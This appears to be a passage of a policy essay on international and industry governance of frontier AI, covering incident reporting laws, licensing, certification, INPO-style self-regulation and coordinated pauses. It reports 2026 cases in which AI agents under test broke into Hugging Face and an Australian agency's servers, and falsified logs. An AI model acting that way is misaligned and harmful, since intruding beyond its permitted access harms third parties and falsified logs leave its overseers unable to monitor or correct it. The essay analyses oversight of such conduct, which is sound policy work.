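| 11 September | Agency staff find the email during a daily check | 84 |
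| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness is real | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

The warning took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The warning then took another nine days to move through the Australian government.

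A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 29 days after discovery. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 15 days of discovery, the prime minister's office would have heard by about day 78, or by about day 66 with a 72-hour limit. Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, so a duty to watch models during tests would probably have helped more than a tighter deadline. Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

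OpenAI did not realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 until after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and described it publicly. The Standard's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report, dates the break-in to 11–13 July and Hugging Face's public account to 16 July. OpenAI's staff found traces of the attack in their logs that weekend. The two companies first spoke on about 20 July, after Hugging Face had called the FBI. People familiar with OpenAI's methods told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an outside researcher later found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since 13 May.

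A channel that carried only warnings from the developer's side would have transmitted nothing throughout that attack, so the channel between Washington and Beijing also needs to allow questions. If a Chinese hospital finds an intruder that behaves like an AI agent, Chinese officials should be able to ask whether an American laboratory is running a test, and American officials would need the legal power to make laboratories check their logs and answer.

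No American official appears in the published timeline of the Australian case, because OpenAI wrote directly to the agency. A company could do that with an ally, but emailing a Chinese ministry to admit a break-in would be far riskier. Even Australia set up a task force to consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. Enforcement would give developers a reason to prevent break-ins, but also a reason not to report them. Aviation encourages reporting by usually sparing American pilots a penalty from the regulator if they report an unintentional mistake to NASA within ten days.

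### Passing a national law

Agreements between governments usually bind companies by committing each government to pass and enforce a law. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must apply its ban to everyone in their territory and admit inspectors to private chemical plants. A government can fine a company, search its offices or close it down, which no international body can do.

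The weakness of binding developers through national law is that the government has to pass the law and then be willing to enforce it. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but took 18 months to pass a law implementing it, and international inspectors did not reach private American plants until 2000. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

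American AI policy is at an earlier stage, since no federal law specifically requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require developers to report events such as a model resisting shutdown, evading oversight or helping to attack critical infrastructure within seven days. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. It would also have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would let a company file an incomplete report and add to it later, which is sensible because OpenAI spent four weeks establishing the facts before it wrote to Australia.

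For now, the American president could promise China a prompt warning of an AI incident but could not make a company provide the facts for it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries need mandatory reporting at home before they can settle when to notify each other. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lee and Hedlin describe the incident reporting bill as stalled. That September, six large companies signed a White House accord promising audits and internal controls, but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

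### Requiring permission first

A government can also forbid companies to sell a product until a regulator has approved it. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the product has harmed anyone, and the company loses money until the product passes the regulator's tests. An international agreement can set those tests, while each country issues its own licences and accepts those of the others.

Aircraft makers already work under such a system. The home regulator certifies a new type of aircraft, and other countries usually accept the certificate after limited checks of their own. Even this well-established system depends on foreign officials believing that the home regulator is independent of the manufacturer and knows what it is approving. The Boeing 737 MAX gave them reason to doubt both. The American regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and it did not fully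 understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and Chinese airlines did not fly it again with passengers for almost four years.

AI regulators would depend on companies at least as heavily. The main federal testing centre in the United States has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one. The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would draw on private expertise instead. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this model, the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety work and could revoke a licence if the verification proved unreliable. But a verifier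 that competes for a developer's business has a reason to be lenient. Lee and Hedlin would have an industry body or a government agency choose and pay the auditors.

Requiring permission to release a model also comes too late to prevent some dangers. Both intrusions of 2026 happened during internal tests, and one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack had never been released. A licence would have prevented neither intrusion unless it also covered how a company trains and tests its models.

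### Certifying the country instead of the company

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose that states set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions. It would check whether each country had adopted and enforced the agreed rules, but would not license companies or inspect individual AI projects. To put pressure on governments that won't regulate, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

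If a developer's home country loses its certificate, the developer can't escape the import ban by improving its own safety work, because customers abroad are no longer allowed to buy from that country at all. The developer and every other exporter that uses its models would then have reason to press their government for better enforcement. In terms of Barrett's theory of treaties, the ban is a penalty on outsiders, which can make it worthwhile for everyone to join.

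The US aviation regulator uses similar pressure. It rates foreign countries on how well they oversee their airlines. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023.

Certification would also expose fewer secrets than laboratory inspections, since the international body would mostly examine laws, budgets and enforcement records. The body would still need to see some evidence from companies, because otherwise a government could pass a strong law and not enforce it.

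The ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because tracing AI through a supply chain is difficult. A customs officer can't tell, for example, whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The ban would be easier to apply to AI services sold directly, such as access to a chatbot.

Powerful countries are also hard to exclude. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about doing business there. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, but did not put it on the list. An AI organisation would face the same problem with the United States or China, because withdrawing either one's certificate would amount to starting a trade war. Certification is therefore unlikely to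 make the two rivals keep their commitments to each other. It looks more useful for bringing other countries into an agreement that both already support.

### Working through private bodies

International organisations often have little money and no power over companies, so they work through intermediaries that have influence. Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl called this "orchestration" in their 2015 book *International Organizations as Orchestrators*. The organisation enlists an intermediary, such as a standards body or an association, by offering it funds, information or public approval. The intermediary then tries to change what companies do. Nobody in the chain gives orders, unlike in delegation, where the intermediary acts under a binding mandate.

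In the late 1990s, the UN Environment Programme had no authority over companies. It joined Ceres, an American network of investors and environmental groups, in building the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for how companies report their effects on the environment and society. Thousands of companies now use the standards. But a company can report its pollution accurately and keep polluting, and it can stop reporting when the figures become embarrassing.

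The joint committee on AI run by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, may be the best-placed intermediary for AI, since American and Chinese experts already meet there. It could define what counts as a reportable incident or set a common format for test results without waiting for a treaty. Such standards become much stronger once governments write them into law, or insurers or large customers require them.

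Orchestration also needs intermediaries that both sides regard as independent. American officials might suspect a Chinese standards body of answering to the state, and Chinese officials could doubt the independence of an American one staffed by the leading developers. Orchestration is therefore better suited to technical definitions than to any rule that would make a company lose its lead.

### What the law requires now

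Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, already have binding duties in several places. Differences in when these duties begin may be a bigger obstacle to a common standard than differences in what they require.

| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duties | Who can inspect | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | No law specific to frontier AI safety | A testing centre with no binding powers | Nothing specific to AI safety |
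| California | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No agency routinely; the attorney general can sue | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| European Union | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties normally above 10^25 operations | The European Commission's AI Office, which can test the model itself | Serious incidents without undue delay; models that reach the higher threshold within two weeks |
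| China | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | The internet regulator and other ministries, including checks of training data and algorithms | Registration and safety assessment, often before launch; serious cybersecurity incidents |

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish what they do, so that officials can check it and learn which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for anyone to write detailed rules with confidence. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies only 72 hours to file a report. The Illinois law is the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

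The Hugging Face intrusion was the first serious test of SB 53. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents had falsified logs, so the official's reading is open to argument. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported under any of the three state laws.

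OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November, the state published its own recommendations for stronger duties, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.

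Even a perfect state law would leave a gap in an agreement with China. Reports under SB 53 go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the federal government but doesn't have to. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the office can accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, so Congress could connect state and federal reporting fairly easily.

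The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Office can demand documents, question a developer and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. In California, the maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the American law firm O'Melveny.

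The EU has also issued a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. The act's reach over unreleased models that a company tests outside Europe is less certain, because the act applies mainly when a company places a model on the European market.

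China's rules have a similar gap. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can review how a model was trained only because the company offers a service to the public. China's general cybersecurity rules require most network operators to report a serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one. But these rules mainly concern attacks and failures on an operator's own network, so a Chinese laboratory whose agent broke into a foreign company might not consider itself covered.

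The Chinese government could close these gaps faster than the American one, since it doesn't need to win a contested vote. It has sent officials to laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But Lee and Hedlin point out that several ministries share responsibility for AI and some lack technical staff. They add that many of the best-qualified people work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs. Chinese companies also disclose little voluntarily. Only five of the ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to research by Concordia AI quoted in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

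### What could become a common standard

Incident reporting is the best starting point, because California, the EU and China all require some form of it already. The governments would mainly have to agree on a narrower type of incident and an earlier point at which developers must report it. Each could require its own developers to notify it within 72 hours of discovering that a model, released or not, had entered someone else's computer system without permission. That rule would have covered both incidents of 2026. It would apply whether or not anyone had died, and regardless of what governments think a chatbot may say.

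Both countries could also adopt tests of whether models help people make biological or chemical weapons, since American and Chinese experts worry about these weapons and each government could run the tests on its own companies. Registration of the largest models might follow. California and the draft Chinese export list both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but no Chinese model released by late October had reached it, so a joint rule with that threshold would at first apply almost entirely to American companies. A threshold of 10^25, as in the EU, would probably cover developers in both countries.

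Other duties are too closely tied to one political system. Chan (2026) notes in *China is scared of AI* that China's rules, including the tests that most new public-facing models must pass before release, mainly address political and social risks. An American agency therefore could not accept a pass as evidence of safety. The EU counts some violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, and China would not want to report these to a foreign government. A general right for foreign inspectors to enter laboratories would raise the same conflict between monitoring and security that has prevented many arms control agreements.

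None of these rules covers military systems. The EU's AI Act excludes models made only for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds comparable exclusions in many other countries. Governments often don't publish their military rules, so outsiders can't tell whether any exist. A common standard built on civilian law would not cover an agent's escape from a defence laboratory, the incident most likely to look like an attack.

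### Models that anyone can download

All four ways of binding companies work best when a company keeps control of its model, and a company that publishes the weights gives up that control. Requiring the original developer to report incidents then yields very little information, because the developer often learns of them from the news.

Publishing a model's weights may also fail to trigger legal duties. Zhao told The Indian Express that publishing weights alone may not count as offering a service to the public in China. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties, but most of these exemptions don't apply to the most capable models. It generally treats someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the change used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who removes them would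 usually have none of a provider's duties.

Governments can do more before a developer publishes a model's weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI have proposed sorting models into three zones. A developer could publish a green model in full. It would release a yellow model in stages, or offer access only through its own servers while it studied the risks. It would hold back a red model until a review was complete. Two governments could adopt these zones even if their general policies on open-source AI differed. They would still have to agree on which tests put a model in the red zone, and on who could overrule a company that had spent heavily on such a model.

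After an open model is published, officials have to turn to whoever runs it. Cloud companies know which customers rent large numbers of chips, and hosting platforms can remove a dangerous version, though not the copies that people have already downloaded. To learn about incidents with open models, a government should probably also require hospitals, banks and utilities to report attacks on them by AI agents, even if they don't know which model was involved.

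### Developers in other countries

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would give companies a reason to move their riskiest work elsewhere. Shipping has a similar problem, because owners can register ships in countries with lax rules. European ports responded in 1982 with a common scheme for inspecting foreign ships, and they can detain an unsafe one whatever flag it flies. Countries that host data centres could do something similar for AI, because a developer needs very large numbers of chips to train a frontier model. They could require the same tests of every customer that rents enough computing power, wherever that customer has its headquarters.

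A smaller country can use its market in the same way, but it has less to bargain with. Australia can fine OpenAI or restrict its services, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. But if Australia alone imposed costly tests, a developer might delay its products there. Several countries with one set of rules would be harder to ignore, which is why a single EU law has influenced companies far outside Europe. Certification by jurisdiction would extend that advantage to smaller states, provided they had helped to write the rules and could afford to meet them. Otherwise, many of them would see it as an arrangement by the two leading AI powers to protect their own companies.

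### Large firms and trade secrets

Small developers make the same complaint about large ones. Safety rules have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion, but 10% for one that earned $50 million. Large developers might therefore welcome strict rules as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 and now wants a stronger one, which could reflect its experience with runaway agents, its interest in keeping rivals out, or both.

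Legislators have mostly answered by exempting small companies. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the act's sponsors, as saying that the bill focuses only on a handful of companies. This protects most start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company can publish a model that helps people make weapons while a large one may sell only low-risk products such as customer service programs. It would be safer to base testing and reporting requirements on the model's capabilities, and to use the developer's size only to decide how much paperwork it owes or whether the government pays for the audit.

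Developers also fear that reports will reveal trade secrets, and an international agreement adds to this fear because a foreign competitor's government may read them. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and its published summaries must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. The AI Incident Reporting Act contains similar protections, but it would also let the Commerce Department share reports with American intelligence agencies. Chinese officials would hesitate to send details to such a system, as would American companies to a Chinese one.

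But a warning can be useful without revealing much about the model. OpenAI's email to Services Australia explained how its agent had run commands on the server without an account or password, and listed what the agent had read and written. This was enough for the agency to find the flaw and start repairing it, and it disclosed nothing about how OpenAI had trained the agent. A developer could give its own government a full report, with logs, and give the foreign government only what the victim needs.

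Even a short notice that a model broke into a well-defended network reveals to a rival how capable the model is. The details could also help an attacker if they leaked before the victim had fixed the weakness. But even without a notice, the victim may well discover the break-in, as Hugging Face did, and would then have to guess who was behind it.

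## Can AI developers sustain cooperation among themselves?

Laws that bind developers take years to pass, but companies can agree on safety measures much sooner. Rivals in other dangerous industries have tried such agreements. Nuclear operators sustained theirs for decades, while chemical companies made similar promises but at first achieved much less.

### Why companies cooperate and why they cheat

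A serious accident at one AI company could hurt all of them, because customers and legislators may not care whose model caused it. Developers also face the same attackers. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so an early warning from one developer can help the rest. Credible self-regulation may also persuade a government not to write stricter rules.

Each company would still prefer the others to pay. Suppose four developers can each spend $200 million a year to cut their own chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%. An accident costs the developer responsible $2 billion and each of the others $1 billion. Each developer's spending then saves it an average of $100 million a year and saves each of the others $50 million. If all four spend, each comes out $50 million ahead. But a developer that spends nothing while the other three pay comes out $150 million ahead.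 Each will therefore be tempted to agree to the spending and then not do it, unless breaking the agreement would cost it more than $100 million in some other way.

A promise to delay a new model is harder to keep than a promise to spend money, because a company that breaks it can also take its rivals' customers.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Much the same thing had happened at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. That December, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*,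 because the companies believed that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives learn one another's at a private annual meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The companies' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade also costs a company money.

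INPO could also force executives out. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room staff had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and in early 1988 INPO's president told the owner that the planned reforms were inadequate. The owner's two most senior executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The regulator tightened its own rules over the same period, so we can't attribute the whole drop to INPO. Rees thought INPO and the regulator needed each other, since executives took INPO's private criticism more seriously when they knew the regulator could shut down their plants.

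After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the idea spread across the Cold War divide. In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall fell, operators from East and West met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Engineers from each side visited the other's plants, and every operator of a commercial nuclear plant eventually joined. Relations between the two sides were already improving, but the founders did not need a treaty or a shared political system, only the belief that a reactor accident on the other side could ruin their own business.

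WANO had less power over its members than INPO. Its reviews were voluntary at first, their results were confidential, and no global insurer or regulator backed them. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member when a tsunami wrecked the plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had focused on how people operated plants and paid little attention to whether the plants' design could survive such a wave. After the disaster, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to design and emergency planning.

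### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988. Members had to accept ten principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. But they assessed themselves, and the association neither published their individual results nor expelled anyone for poor ones.

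Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was. They then estimated what a factory of a given size and industry would normally emit, scored companies as cleaner or dirtier than expected, and followed the scores over time.

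Members improved no faster than non-members, and on some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could use membership to improve their reputation without improving their conduct. The companies reported their own emissions and chose whether to join, so the study can't fully separate the programme's effect from other differences between the two groups. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), who tried to correct for that choice, found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

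In a companion study, however, the same two economists found that membership cut accidents at a plant by about two-thirds. An explosion makes the news and destroys the company's equipment, while steady pollution attracts less attention and mostly harms other people, so companies probably followed the codes that served their own interests. The association later required outside certification.

| | INPO | WANO in its early years | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
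|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | INPO staff and people from rival plants | People from other operators, by invitation | Each company checked itself |
| Cost of doing badly | Higher premiums, embarrassment, pressure on executives | Mostly private criticism | Almost none |
| Outside backing | A national regulator that could close plants | Varied by country | Environmental law, but no link to the codes |
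| Competition between members | Weak, since most served separate areas | Weak | Strong |

The last row matters as much as the penalties. Most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost few customers by helping another company's engineers. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers do too, and most of them compete for the same customers.

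### What AI developers have promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out the level at which risks would be intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or release the model.

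By December 2025, METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted 12 companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese. Elon Musk's xAI had issued only a draft by the Paris deadline and finished it in August 2025. The same month, 60 British legislators accused Google of breaking its promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. None of these companies faced a formal penalty.

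Companies' earlier promises to the White House, made in 2023, had a similar record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%. The scores measure public evidence, so a company with good but secret security would also have scored badly, though its rivals could not have relied on security they couldn't see.

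Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu, signed their own commitments in December 2024 through a state-backed industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and study frontier risks. These commitments overlap a good deal with the Seoul ones, but don't require a company to name a danger at which it would stop. Chinese developers still disclose little about their safety tests, though Z.ai has since helped propose the green, yellow and red zones for releasing models.

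Under competition, AI companies have weakened even the promises they wrote for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless adequate safeguards were ready beforehand, explaining that stopping alone would do little good while others carried on. A government in a stag hunt reasons the same way when it no longer trusts the others to cooperate.

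In the newest American agreement, the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six signatories promised audits, internal controls and oversight by their boards, Infosecurity Magazine reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's design is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. In California and the EU, the law now requires the largest developers to do some of what they voluntarily promised in Seoul.

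### Sharing warnings

Developers have cooperated best on exchanging warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats, and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

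This resembles the part of INPO's work that spreads lessons from near misses. It lasts because each company gains from the warnings it receives and loses little by giving one. Having rivals in common also helps companies cooperate. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use the Forum to exchange information about rivals that distil their models. This exchange protects their profits as well as their safety, and unites American developers partly against Chinese ones.

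The Frontier Model Forum does not inspect or grade its members. In a May 2026 brief, it distinguished voluntary sharing between companies from incident reporting, and warned that a system designed for both could do neither well (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The distinction is sensible, since engineers will say more to each other if a regulator isn't listening. But relying on voluntary sharing leaves the Forum without INPO's means of finding faults that a company has missed or would rather hide. For example, OpenAI could not have told other members in July 2026 that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face, because it did not know.

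### The 2026 calls to slow down

That attack shifted the debate from safeguards to the speed of AI development. OpenAI then paused some training and put off work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that developers might have to pace AI so that society could adapt.

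On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

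Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had pursued their goal so single-mindedly that a more capable group might do enormous damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet.

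The essay sets out three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and let them report incidents. Anthropic committed itself only to this step. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law hindered agreement. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. In Holland & Knight's example of how a limit might work, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety checks before its developer trained it further or released it.

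Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan the same day. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan. He argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models, since nobody will buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*). That reason is weakest when the victims are not the customers, as in the Hugging Face attack. Trump rejected the slowdown and called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

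On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei shifted his focus from voluntary cooperation to legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposals would require developers to assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block it. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work. Amodei argued that self-regulation was not enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

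Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. They are still better evidence of intent than a signature, because a company that delays training loses ground to rivals that don't. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic can end these measures at any time.

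Some critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has written a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules to serve themselves. According to Clubic, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly looking for an excuse to form a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race.

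The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* raises the question of who would inspect the companies. METR takes no money from AI developers, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a contract large enough to give Accenture a reason to keep its client happy. INPO, the nuclear power industry's inspection body, also depends on the companies it inspects, but all of them pay for it, so it can risk offending one.

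Amodei's November proposals partly answer the critics. They would apply only to frontier companies, let states set stricter rules and leave developers liable for harm. Small firms would therefore avoid most of the burden, but a newcomer would become subject to the limits just as it caught up with the leaders. Anthropic could benefit, as the critics say, but that doesn't show the plan would fail. INPO's members were self-interested too, and INPO worked in large part because they wanted to protect their own plants.

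Amodei's position on China is harder to fit into a cooperative plan. In his essays, he rejects a full pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he calls for the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China. He also wants to limit Chinese access to data centres abroad. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, described the plan as a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

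The plan also has a timing problem. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous. If American developers slow down alone, they use up their lead. The Singapore Consensus estimated that the best open models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A two-year slowdown would therefore need either Chinese restraint or controls strict enough to slow China as well, and stricter controls would make Chinese restraint less likely.

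### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

American competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever their justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks very much like a limit on output.

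Felstead applies the law to a scheme that Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing*. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume only once the model meets agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to the scheme.

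| How developers pause | Legal risk | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement | Weak, since others may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders pauses | Moderate, since one company's failed test still stops another's work | Stronger |
| All sign one agreement to pause | High, since a court may treat it as illegal in itself | Strong, if they can verify it |
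| A law requires all of them to pause | Very low | Strong, if the government enforces it |

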